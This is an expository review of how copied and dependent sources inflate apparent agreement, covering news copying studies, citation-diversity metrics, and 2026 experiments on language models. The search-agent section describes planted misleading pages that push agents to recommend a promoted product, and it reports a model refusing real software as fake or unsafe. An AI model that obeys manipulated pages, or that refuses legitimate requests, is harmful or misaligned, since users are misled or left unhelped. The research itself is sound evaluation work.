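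Knowing how strongly sources are correlated isn't enough to tell whether their agreement is good evidence. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, criticizes a proposed proof that agreement among more independent experts is always more reliable. Experts who depend on one another agree more often, but the extra agreement could be on true claims or on false ones, and the amount of dependence doesn't determine which. Suppose a press release is equally likely to be right or wrong. One newspaper repeats it whenever it is right and half the time when it is wrong. Another repeats three quarters of all press releases at random. Each has a 75% chance of repeating this release, but a repeat by the first newspaper doubles the odds that the release is right, while a repeat by the second leaves them unchanged.

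### When the sources' reliability is unknown

The calculations so far assume that the agent knows how reliable its sources are. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann use a model in which the agent has to learn this too. Each source is either reliable or unreliable. A reliable source reports a claim only if the claim is true, while an unreliable source reports it with some fixed probability whether or not it is true.

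Suppose each source has a 60% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one reports the claim half the time, whether or not it is true. A source then reports a true claim with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the same numbers as before. We can now also calculate how agreement changes the agent's estimate of how reliable each source that reported the claim is.

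| Independent reports of the claim | Chance that the claim is true | Chance that a given source is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 60% |
| 1 | 50% | 38% |
| 2 | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 94% | 71% |

A single report makes the claim more believable but the source less believable, because an unlikely claim is a sign that the source may be guessing. A second report restores the source's reputation and a third improves it, since sources that guess would be less likely to agree. If the second and third reports are copies, the agent should still use the row for one report. An agent that misses the copying would believe the claim too strongly and trust the source too much next time.

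Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when it is unlikely to happen by chance. Someone guessing might well say that a data centre will use "a lot" of power, but is very unlikely to say 297 megawatts. Two independent sources that both give this exact figure would be strong evidence for it. But copying also produces exact matches, which is why a shared error is a useful sign of copying.

The model doesn't account for sources that are biased in the same direction. A company and its trade association might both exaggerate a project's size without either copying the other, and their agreement would then be much weaker evidence than the table implies.

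### Whether people notice a repeated source

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested whether people discount agreement that comes from a single source. Each of their five experiments had 240 participants in three groups. One group read four articles in favour of a claim, each citing a different source, and one article against. A second group read the same number on each side, but the four articles in favour all cited the same source. A baseline group read one article on each side. Participants then rated their agreement with the claim from 0 to 100. The table shows how far the first two groups' ratings were above the baseline group's.

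| Experiment | Four different sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| 1. News articles on Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| 2. Student essays on a Swedish tax | +12 | +11 |
| 3. As 1, but naming the sources before rating | +14 | +11 |
| 4. As 1, only people who had said different sources are more believable | +20 | +14 |
| 5. News articles on a bear at a school | +23 | +4 |

In the first three experiments, the differences between the two columns were small and not statistically significant. Participants had generally noticed the sources, since they could pick them out of a list at well above chance. The fourth experiment's result is less clear. Half of its participants had said beforehand that articles with different sources were more believable, and for them the difference was six points. This wasn't significant either, but with only about 40 people in each group, the experiment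 could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

In the bear experiment, people did discount the repeated source. Four articles quoting one student obviously add no new sighting. The value of a repeated source is less obvious for economic forecasts, because four experts may all use the same official data, and an expert whom four journalists chose to quote may be unusually good. Some apparent errors could therefore be reasonable guesses about how the articles came about.

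Later studies support this explanation in part. UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) describes an experiment with tweets about election polls. People found agreement between pollsters more convincing than repetition of one poll when they understood that the pollsters had gathered their evidence separately. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2022), in *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear*, used social media posts about 12 varied claims. In two experiments, it made no difference whether four posts had the same source or different ones. Independence mattered in a third experiment, where the posts made clear that the source had shaped the writer's opinion, but the effect was very small.

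Averages also hide differences between people. In *Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types* (2024), Alister, Ransom and colleagues had each participant judge 60 claims, enough to measure individual habits. Only about a third of participants were influenced by whether the sources were independent, and a quarter of those were more persuaded when everyone cited the same source.

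People seem to get better at discounting a repeated source as they see more posts. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people up to ten posts that supported one side of a debate about genetically modified crops. After four posts, people were about equally confident whether the posts cited one expert or several. With more posts, confidence kept rising for people who saw new experts but levelled off for those who saw the same one again. But the researchers excluded participants who misremembered the single expert as several, and these are the readers most likely to be misled. The experiments also covered only one topic.

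Richardson, Davis and Keil (2025), in *Agenda setting and The Emperor's New Clothes*, report that people also work out who may be following whom from speakers' social status and the order in which they give their opinions. Publication dates offer a similar clue on the web, though they show only who could have copied whom.

Human graders are an uncertain standard for research agents because they may find four copies of one source about as convincing as four separate investigations, especially on a technical subject. An evaluator who wants graders to judge how well an agent weighed its evidence should first trace the report's citations and show the graders which ones share an origin.

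## Whether many domains mean many independent sources

An answer that cites ten domains may not have ten independent sources, because a domain only identifies who published a page, and the publisher may have taken the claim from someone else. Many evaluations still count domains because a program can read them from the links, while tracing every citation to its origin takes time. This count makes an answer with ten domains look better supported than one that cites a single site ten times.

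### What the usual measures record

Diversity measures group the cited pages by domain. The simplest measures are the number of domains and the share of pages from the most cited one. Entropy uses the shares of all the domains. It is 0 when every page comes from one domain and highest when the pages are spread evenly. Another formula gives an "effective" number of domains, in which rarely cited domains count for less.

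The table shows these measures for the eight pages about the data centre, grouped first by domain and then by origin. The county permit counts as a separate origin for now. In the formulas, p is each group's share of the pages.

| Measure | Formula | By domain | By origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | Count | 8 | 2 |
| Share of the largest group | Largest p | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Entropy | −Σ p log₂ p | 3 bits | 0.54 bits |
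| Effective number | 1/Σ p² | 8 | 1.28 |

Grouping the pages by domain gives them the best score eight pages can get on every measure, even though seven of them repeat the same press release.

Studies of AI search engines mostly use these measures to check whether an engine keeps citing the same few sites. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) pooled the citations from many answers and found that the number of effective domains ranged from 42.5 for Google to 60.6 for ChatGPT. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every cited domain gets the same number of citations and close to 1 if a few get nearly all of them. The average was 0.715, so a small number of sites received most of the citations. These results describe an engine's citations as a whole, but they don't measure the support for any particular claim.

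The Gini coefficient can also be misleading as a measure of variety. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines. ChatGPT cited the most domains (3,964) but had the highest Gini coefficient (0.648). A long list of sites that each appear once makes the distribution more unequal, even though it adds variety.

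A single answer nearly always cites many domains. In *Scoring With the Engine*, the average ChatGPT answer cited 17.8 pages on 15.2 domains, and the average Copilot answer cited 4.5 pages on 4.2. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* that a test of independence based on distinct websites "passes almost always" with real search results. They therefore count what they call evidence roots, which are roughly the same as origins.

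*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) has 100 main scenarios in which pages on different domains all lead back to one weak origin, such as an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. Of these, 96 have a matching version in which at least two primary records independently support the claim. Every page in the weak versions is already on a different domain, so the well-supported versions can't score higher on domain diversity.

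### How often news articles are copies

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured how often news outlets publish near-copies of each other's articles. They randomly sampled 200,000 English-language articles from CC-News, a public archive. The articles came from 6,877 outlets and were dated 2017 to 2019. A program that compares wording linked 37,705 of them (18.9%) to a near-copy at another outlet. These articles formed 12,243 chains, most of which had only two outlets, though 835 had six or more.

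The 18.9% figure is a lower bound for that archive because the sample holds only about 28% of it. If an article had only one copy in the archive, that copy would be missing from the sample about 72% of the time, and the program would count the article as uncopied. The program also misses thoroughly reworded copies. It makes some false matches, mostly because of shared boilerplate such as login notices, but the figure was still 18.9% after the researchers removed the boilerplate.

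The figure is weaker evidence about what research agents read today, because the articles predate ChatGPT, which has made rewriting much easier, and because an agent doesn't pick news articles at random.

To find out why the articles matched, Metales and colleagues labelled 150 of the linked pairs.

| Relationship | Meaning | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wire copy | Both outlets carry the same news agency story | 52 |
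| Same owner | Titles in one media group share an article | 40 |
| Syndication | An outlet licenses material from a publisher other than an agency | 22 |
| Press release | Both outlets reproduce the same release or statement | 8 |
| Aggregator | One site republishes another's article | 1 |
| Detector error | The pages share boilerplate but carry different stories | 27 |

Shared ownership and syndication together account for 62 pairs, more than wire copy does, so an evaluator who looked only for agency credits would miss many of the copies. The exact split is less certain. An AI assistant drafted the labels, and two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs, 70 of them linked, without seeing its drafts. They agreed every time on whether one of these relationships existed, but on only 84 of the exact labels. They most often disagreed about newspapers in one group that all carried the same agency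 story, which fits two of the categories.

The eight press-release pairs probably understate how much news comes from press releases, because a reporter who rewrites a release leaves little matching text. Metales and colleagues also labelled 250 pairs with similar headlines and several names in common but little shared wording. The two labellers agreed on 163 pairs that clearly covered the same event. Of these, 100 were independent reports and 63 (39%) came from the same source. The pairs were not a random sample of news, so the percentage may not hold elsewhere, but it suggests that different wording is weak evidence of independence.

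Older British research looked for this kind of dependence directly. *A compromised Fourth Estate?* (Lewis, Williams and Franklin, 2008) examined 2,207 newspaper items and 402 broadcast items from two weeks in 2006. The project's full report, *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues), found that 60% of the newspaper articles came wholly or mainly from agencies, other media or publicity material. Publicity material was the main source for 19% of the articles, counting only cases where the researchers could find the original.

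Publicity material often reached newspapers through news agency stories, which many journalists treated as authoritative. Some journalists used both a press release and an agency's rewrite of it. A reader who saw both credited might think the agency had confirmed the release.

Nicholls (2019), in *Detecting Textual Reuse in News Stories, At Scale*, later used software to compare the wording of British news stories and found less reuse of both agency copy and press releases. Nicholls considers the agency figure robust but is less sure about the press release figure. Part of the difference from the earlier study may come from the method, since text-matching software can't detect a press release that a journalist has paraphrased.

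### Copies and AI-written pages in AI answers

AI search tools sometimes cite a copy when the original is available. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes tests that Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran in February 2025. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. For every excerpt they chose, an ordinary Google search returned the original in its first three results.

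Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions of *Texas Tribune* articles for three of the ten excerpts, even though Perplexity had a partnership with the newspaper. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a *USA Today* article, although *USA Today* blocks ChatGPT's crawler, the program that collects pages for it. A copy may support a sentence as well as the original does, but if an agent cites the original for one sentence and the copy for the next, a domain count records one article as two sources.

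CJR gives examples of syndicated citations but no overall rate, and the researchers ran each query only once. They also asked the tools to identify excerpts, which is different from researching a question, and the tools have changed a great deal since then. The tests therefore show that the problem exists, but not how common it is in current research agents.

More recently, Zhao and colleagues examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, the search assistant of the Chinese company Tencent, all of which an automatic checker had already accepted as correct. In 85 of them (33.2%), the several pages cited for the main claim all had the same origin. Another 27 had no valid citation or only one supporting source. So 37% of the 229 answers that appeared to offer several sources had only one. The data are mainly Chinese and from a single service, so other agents may do better or worse.

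Allaham and Diakopoulos ran a detector of AI-written text on 19,154 pages cited by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. It labelled about 16% of them as AI-generated, ranging from about 7% for ChatGPT to 28% for Copilot. Of the flagged pages, 97.1% were outside the 25 most-cited domains, on the little-known sites that add most to a domain count. One site with 28 flagged pages described itself as an "AI-powered research tool", so some answers were citing the output of another AI system.

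The true share may be higher. On 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written text, the same detector missed about 31%, assuming AI wrote all of them. But labeling a page as AI-written doesn't show where its information came from. A reporter might gather new facts and have a language model write them up, and a human writer might only paraphrase a press release. The concern is that a language model can easily turn one source into many differently worded pages, each on its own domain.

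### Shared owners, data and methods

Two sources can depend on the same thing without either copying the other. The table gives some common cases.

| What the sources share | Error that could affect both | What may still be separate |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The owner promotes or suppresses a story | Each newsroom's reporting |
| Dataset | Someone collected or recorded the data wrongly | The analysis |
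| Funder | Unwelcome results stay unpublished | The measurements |
| Interviewee | The person is mistaken or lying | Each reporter's record of the conversation |
| Method | The method doesn't suit this case | The data that go into it |
| Study participants | The group is unusual | The researchers' statistical choices |

Whether sources like these count as independent depends on the claim. If two reporters separately interview the same engineer, their articles confirm each other about what the engineer said, but not about whether it is true. Two medical papers may also analyse the same cohort, a group of people whom researchers follow over time. The second paper can reveal a mistake in the first one's calculations, but not that the cohort was unusually healthy, even if the papers have different authors and journals.

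Zhao and colleagues give their judge, a language model, written rules for such cases. Several channels of one organization count as one root, as do several queries to one dataset. Separate first-hand reports on the same event count as separate roots, and so does an independent analysis that adds its own checks. A page that only summarizes other outlets adds no root. These rules are sensible, but they treat different interviews as separate evidence even if the reporters spoke to the same person, so they would seem to count the two articles about the engineer as independent.

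A source's financial interest doesn't make its information wrong. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a seller's product comparison may contain accurate specifications. A summary becomes misleading when it leaves out the seller's interest and presents the comparison as independent. In the data-centre example, an agent can reasonably report the 300-megawatt figure as long as it attributes it to the company.

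The county permit is a harder case. Suppose the company wrote 180 megawatts on its application and a clerk filed the form without checking it. The company would then be the source for all eight pages, including the one on the county's website. If the permit had also listed 300 megawatts, it would have looked like government confirmation of the press release, even though the county hadn't checked the figure.

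The permit and the press release give different figures, so the permit still isn't a copy of the release. The company gave the figures to different audiences and may have had different reasons to distort each one. For example, it might exaggerate the site's size to impress investors and understate it to the county if larger sites face a stricter review. But both figures come from the company, so an agent that reports them shouldn't describe the permit as an independent check.

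The county would add some evidence if someone there could have caught a mistake, just as a newspaper does when it checks a figure before printing it. For example, a county engineer might have calculated the power draw from the company's list of planned equipment, and so could have corrected the company's arithmetic, though not necessarily the list. An evaluator can ask whether the county would have recorded a different number if the company's number had been wrong. The permit file often doesn't show this, and then the permit's independence is unknown.

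### One domain with several origins

Domain counts can also understate how many independent sources an agent used. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's data, PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers run by the US National Library of Medicine, was the second most-cited domain, behind Wikipedia. They classify it as a government site, and it accounts for about two fifths of the citations to government sites among the 25 most-cited domains. But the papers come from many journals and research groups, and the library didn't carry out the studies and doesn't vouch for their findings.

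Suppose an agent cites four trials of a drug, all from this archive and each with its own patients. The citations have four origins but only one domain, so their entropy is 0. If the evaluator penalizes repeated domains, the agent could raise its score by keeping one trial and replacing the others with articles about it from three different newspapers. Its citations would then span four domains but have only one origin.

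Court archives and official records raise the same problem. The county's permit file might contain the company's application, a letter from the electricity supplier about the connection it has to build, and a neighbour's noise measurement. These documents come from three different parties, but all are on the county's domain.

### What domain diversity is good for

An answer that relies on one publisher reflects that publisher's choices about what to cover and whom to quote. On a disputed policy question, citing several publishers makes the reader more likely to see more than one point of view. This helps only if the articles differ, because ten sites that carry the same news agency story give only one account.

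Using several domains also limits the damage if one publisher fails, for example because its site goes offline or a reporter turns out to have invented quotations. The pooled measures help in judging this risk, because a site that supplies a large share of an engine's citations could spread one error to many answers. If an original article disappears, a syndicated copy preserves what it said, even though the copy was never separate evidence.

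Consulting several search engines brings in more pages. In *Scoring With the Engine*, 96.4% of the 528 cited web addresses appeared in only one of the four engines' answers. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) likewise found that fewer than half of the links in Google's AI-written summaries were among the first ten ordinary results. But neither comparison shows whether the additional pages had different origins, because four engines could each cite a different copy of one story. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) also leaves open how much readers benefit from the variety.

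### Counting origins for each claim

A better measure of confirmation is the number of distinct origins per claim. For each claim in an answer, the evaluator takes the cited pages that support it, groups them by origin and counts the groups. An agent that cites pages 3, 4 and 5 for the 300-megawatt figure is citing three domains, but the pages share one origin.

The evaluator needs to count the independent origins for each claim, because a total for the whole answer can mislead. Suppose the agent reports both figures, citing the press release for 300 megawatts and the permit for 180. If the county produced its own number, the answer has two origins, but each figure has only one, so neither is confirmed by a second origin.

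Claims also vary in how many origins they need, and one is enough for the claim that the company announced 300 megawatts. Zhao and colleagues give an answer at most 3 out of 7 if its main claim has only one origin, which seems too harsh for such a claim. This cap can also penalize an agent for a shortage of evidence, since the agent can't honestly cite a second origin if the search didn't find one. A fairer score would compare the origins an agent cited with those available in the candidate pool.

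A small language model can do part of this work with fairly little computation. Zhao and colleagues trained one to judge answers on citations, independence and the handling of conflicts. It matched the reference score on 83.9% of their test cases and generated about 2,100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer. A much larger model, GLM-5.3-Flash, matched on 86.6% but generated about 13,400. Both models read only the pages that the search had retrieved, so if two articles come from one press release and neither mentions it, the judge may count them as separate sources.

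Tracing a claim beyond those pages takes more work. In the data-centre example, someone has to find the right link or credit at each of the four steps from the blog to the press release, and sometimes there is none. According to Boumans et al. (2018), the few studies that had traced agency copy in newspapers found that it was rarely credited. *Source Attribution* (MacLaughlin, Wihbey and colleagues, 2020) used 64,784 health science articles and 23,068 press releases to study whether a model could infer which parts of an article came from a press release without access to that release. An evaluator could use such a model to choose which passages to investigate, but someone would still have to find the release.

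An evaluator can reduce the work by tracing only the claims on which an answer's conclusion depends. When some pages can't be traced, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number. If five pages support a claim, and two lead to the same press release while the other three can't be traced, the claim has between one and four origins. It has one if the three untraced pages also used the release, and four if each had its own origin.

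## Whether models count copies as confirmation

An agent that reads five copies of one press release may correctly count them as one report. To test this, researchers show a model a claim once and then several times, and measure how much its answer changes. A copy made without checking the claim should not change the answer. Three experiments from 2026 did this in different settings, and in all three, some models became more willing to accept a claim when more pages carried it. The results differ on whether repeating a single source is enough to cause this.

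### Choosing between two conflicting answers

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each question came with two tables about an invented person, company, building or other entity, and the tables differed in only one entry. One might give Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987, and the model had to pick a date. There were 7,440 such pairs. Because the entities don't exist, a model couldn't know the answer from its training.

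To measure how much a source matters, Schuster and colleagues first showed the tables without sources and recorded the probability that the model gave each answer. Then they attached an invented source to each table and recorded the probabilities again:

preference = probability with sources − probability without sources

Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a 50% chance at first, and 62% when a government registry supports it and a social media user supports the other date. The model's preference for the government source is the difference, 12 percentage points. Subtracting the initial figure removes any bias toward a particular date, and showing every pair in both orders offsets the tendency to pick whichever table comes first.

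All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one labelled as having no source. Eleven of them ranked government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. In the combined ranking, government came first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. These preferences are reasonable when a model has no other evidence, since a civil registry, for example, is a good source for a date of birth.

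The models' stated opinions were a less reliable guide. When Schuster and colleagues asked a model directly which of two sources was more credible, the model's answer contradicted its behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons.

The researchers then set one government source against social media in three ways.

| Evidence on the social media side | Average change in preference | Which side the models favoured |
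|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate table | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points | Social media |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points | Government |

Showing one user's table twice had nearly the same effect as adding a second user, even though it added no source. Naming a second user without repeating the table had little effect. So these models responded mainly to the repeated text and hardly to the number of users it came from.

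Even the way software divides a text can change its influence. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small open models the same 160 words of evidence, either as one record or split into four. Splitting one document raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging text from four separate sources into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points. No words were repeated, so a model can overcount a single document merely because a search tool returned it in pieces.

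Schuster and colleagues tried to correct the effect by prompting models to assess the credibility of the sources on each side and telling them that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". The prompt weakened the effect, but only the largest Llama model returned to the ranking it had shown without repetition.

Training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, to answer questions with a repeated table the way the original answered them without the repeat. They trained it on newspapers and individuals, then tested it with a prompt about credibility on government and social media. In comparisons between a government source and a table with no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points, a cut of 79.2%. The model's ordinary preference for the government also shrank, from 29.6 to 21.5 points. In comparisons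 between government and social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

This is a large improvement, though on only one small model. The training may also overcorrect. After it, the model treated two users with separate tables more like two users named above one table. That is right if one user copied the other, but if each had checked the date, the two together deserve more weight than one. The training examples contained only exact repeats, so the model learned to ignore repetition rather than to count how many independent sources a claim has.

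### Judging one claim from several reports

Metales and colleagues, who measured how often news outlets copy one another, also tested four models as fact-checkers. Each model read one-sentence reports, each with the name of an invented outlet, and answered "True" or "False" to a claim, such as that a person called Ta Tasken was born in Lima. The table shows how often each model accepted 80 false claims about invented people.

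| What the model saw | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three different wordings from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
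| Three copies, with a table listing their shared source | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |

Without any report, no model accepted more than 1% of the claims. A model can't check facts about someone who doesn't exist, and the models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so accepting a claim isn't in itself a mistake here. The relevant comparison is between rows, because a model that gave copies no extra weight would accept a claim as often with three copies as with one report.

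Llama 3.2 and phi4 clearly gave copies extra weight. For Llama 3.2, 52 of the 80 claims changed from "False" to "True" when three copies replaced one report, and none changed back. The effect depended heavily on the outlet names. Three copies from a single outlet did not persuade Llama 3.2 of any claim, while phi4 responded to both the repetition and the number of outlets. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost every claim after one report, so extra copies could hardly raise its acceptance rate.

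When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to choose between "True" and "False", its acceptance of claims rose from 64% to 76% with copies, which is not a statistically significant difference. When it could also answer "Unsure", it accepted 11% of the claims after one report, 59% after three copies and 100% after three different wordings. The forced choice had hidden most of the effect, because the model accepted many single reports that it would otherwise have answered with "Unsure". With the "Unsure" option, phi4's acceptance rose from 33% to 96%.

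When a note said that the three copies were reprints of one wire story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims, including the true claims about invented people. This is an overcorrection, because it had accepted 64% of single reports. Metales and colleagues conclude that the model treated the note as a warning and did not count sources. The "Unsure" option makes this behaviour look milder, because the model then answered "Unsure" to every claim with the note and accepted only 11% of single reports. Without that option, it probably considered the claims unproven and answered "False" because it had no better choice.

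The model also followed the note when it conflicted with other clues. Labelling three different wordings as rewrites of one story cut acceptance from 100% to 36%. But a false assurance that three identical copies were independent didn't significantly raise acceptance for any model. Developers who add notes about shared sources to a prompt should therefore check that the notes are correct, because a wrong one could make a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro reject real news. The note had no significant effect on Llama 3.2 or phi4.

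One result suggests that the models have some grasp of how news works. When the three identical reports carried the names Reuters, AP and BBC News, phi4 accepted 55% of the claims and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 50%, less than when the outlets were unknown. Lower acceptance is sensible here because rival agencies rarely publish the same sentence independently. But the models reacted this way only to identical text. When the reports were worded differently under the same three names, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 97% of the claims.

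More copies didn't always persuade models more. With ten copies, Llama 3.2's acceptance fell to 44% and phi4's fell to 50%, partly because it sometimes ran out of space before reaching a verdict. Testing only ten copies would have understated how strongly these two models respond to three.

Prior knowledge offered some protection against repeated false claims. When the claims contradicted well-known facts, three copies raised phi4's acceptance from 7% to 24% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 6% to 16%. However, the models accepted genuine updates to those facts no more often. After three copies, phi4 accepted 20% of the updates and Gemini 2.5 Pro 11%.

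### Recommending a product after a search

In both of these experiments, the model received its evidence in the prompt. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that searched for evidence, using a framework called SearchGEO. Thirteen models answered 44 questions that call for a recommendation, divided equally between health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each model answered every question seven times, making 308 cases per model. One run used ordinary search results, and in the other six, misleading pages promoting a particular product replaced one or three of the results. An attempt to mislead the agent succeeded if its final answer recommended that product.

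Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the product, and GPT-5.4 mini recommended it in 0.8% of the runs with misleading results. The rate was 12.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 21.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. No model recommended the product in runs with ordinary results. These rates don't show how often agents mislead people in everyday use, because the test guaranteed that the first search would return the misleading pages.

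The kind of support made a large difference. Averaged over the 13 models, the success rates were:

| Misleading evidence | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One source that appears authoritative | 14.2% |
| Three agreeing sources that don't cite one another | 24.8% |
| Three sources linked by citations | 37.2% |
| The other three conditions | 0.3% to 2.4% |

Sources linked by citations were the most persuasive on average, although they should have been the easiest to discount, because the citations show that the later pages drew on the earlier ones. But this group always included a source that appeared authoritative, so the result doesn't prove that citing one another makes sources more convincing.

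Chen and colleagues then varied the number of sources, using only Gemini 3 Flash, the model most easily misled. The success rate was 39% with one source, 55% with two and 77% with three, when the sources were distinct and didn't cite one another. When they showed the same source two or three times instead of once, the rate stayed about the same. Moving the misleading pages up or down the list had no significant effect.

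The rise from 39% to 77% is too large to be chance, but the comparison with repetition is not exact. The repeated source was institutional, while the distinct sources were of several types, so the tests differed in more than the number of sources. The figures are also a little noisy, since the same model's rate with three distinct sources was 73% in the main experiment.

Some of the rise was arguably reasonable, because the three pages looked like separate sources and nothing in them revealed that one party was behind them all. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no rule based only on what reports contain can always reach the right conclusion. A pair of reports in which one copies the other can look identical to a pair in which both are independent, but the correct conclusions differ. An agent would need other evidence, such as who published the pages and when.

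Some models did better than Gemini 3 Flash with the same pages, apparently in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged some results as possibly coordinated and answered from the rest. GPT-5.4 mini searched only 1.4 times per question on average, and Chen and colleagues suspect that it relied more on what it had learned in training. They also prompted three weaker models to examine sources, resist instructions hidden in pages and look for two or three independent sources before accepting a claim. The attack success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7. Because the prompt included so much other advice, these drops can't be credited to the request for independent sources alone.

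### Rejecting what is real

An agent can also avoid being misled if it trusts almost nothing. Chen and colleagues tested for this with ten questions about OpenClaw, a real AI assistant that users can extend with add-ons called skills. The agent had to recommend a skill for a job such as handling payroll.

With ordinary search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer to any of the ten questions, and in eight cases it rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4 mini gave a sensible answer every time. With misleading pages that promoted a nonexistent skill, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all ten, while GPT-5.4 mini recommended all ten and gave the command to install them. In 18 further cases covering three such assistants, GPT-5.4 mini accepted the nonexistent skill 17 times, the larger GPT-5.5 accepted it 16 times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never accepted it.

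GPT-5.4 mini's 0.8% in the main experiment therefore poorly predicted its behavior with unfamiliar products. Chen and colleagues suspect that it relied mostly on prior knowledge in the main experiment. That would explain the difference, because it would have known little about the unfamiliar products.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped rejecting OpenClaw when the researchers changed four of the questions so that the skill would only read information and not act on it, although the model still usually failed to give a useful answer. It rejected nothing real in three checks on another assistant or in eight on ordinary developer tools. The problem may be limited to OpenClaw and to high-stakes tasks, but these samples are far too small to estimate how common it is.

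Gemini 2.5 Pro made a similar error when it rejected true claims because of a note about their source. In both cases, a test with only false claims and nonexistent products would have given the model a perfect score.

### Why the results on repetition differ

The three experiments gave different answers when the same source appeared more than once.

| | Schuster and colleagues | Metales and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
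|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose between two answers | Judge one claim | Recommend a product after searching |
| Models in this test | 13 open models | Llama 3.2, phi4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Same source repeated | All models favoured the repeated answer | Large rise for phi4, no rise for Llama 3.2 or Gemini 2.5 Pro | No clear change |
| Several named sources | Strong effect when each had its own table | Large rise for Llama 3.2 and phi4 | Rise from 39% to 77% |

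Even if newer models are better at ignoring repetition, that can't fully explain the different results, because the first two experiments both tested the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. It favoured a repeated table from one social media user, yet rejected every claim that one outlet repeated three times. Metales and colleagues used a compressed version of the model, but the task probably matters more, since compression seems unlikely to account for a complete reversal.

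When a model has to choose between two equally plausible dates, even a slight influence can decide its choice. Gemma 3 4B originally preferred government sources to social media by only 3.4 points, so a small influence was enough to reverse its ranking. A model judging a single claim has no rival answer to compare it with, and can reject the claim if the evidence looks weak. A search agent has more information, including several genuine results and its own knowledge, and can recommend something else.

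A yes-or-no measure of success can also miss small effects. Chen and colleagues scored how far each answer moved towards the promoted product, even when the agent didn't recommend it. In 9.6% of the failed attempts with one authoritative-looking source, the answer still moved noticeably. Repeating that source might have produced more of these shifts without changing the success rate.

Wording is another likely reason. Schuster and colleagues repeated tables exactly, even when they attributed them to two different users, whereas the distinct sources in the search experiment had different texts as well as different names. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also more persuaded by different wordings than by identical copies, which suggests that some newer models recognize an exact copy but not a rewritten one. Llama 3.2 showed the opposite pattern. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Ross and colleagues in which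 duplicates and paraphrases barely improved a model's answers, but a more diverse set of documents improved them a lot.

Model size and generation may still matter, since Phi4 responded to one outlet repeating itself and the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. But in the first experiment, even the models with 70 billion parameters or more favoured the repeated table. Those models answered without step-by-step reasoning, and such reasoning might have helped them notice the repetition. Separating these explanations would require giving the same models all three tasks and varying the wording and the number of outlets in each.

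Repetition by a single site matters less for a research agent than copies across sites, because copies on the web usually appear under different names, often with some rewording. The experiments also agree most about copies of this kind. In the data-centre example, the company's figure appears on seven sites, including two newspapers and a trade site with its own wording. A model could ignore a page that its search returned twice and still count these sites as several confirmations.

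### Models from late 2026

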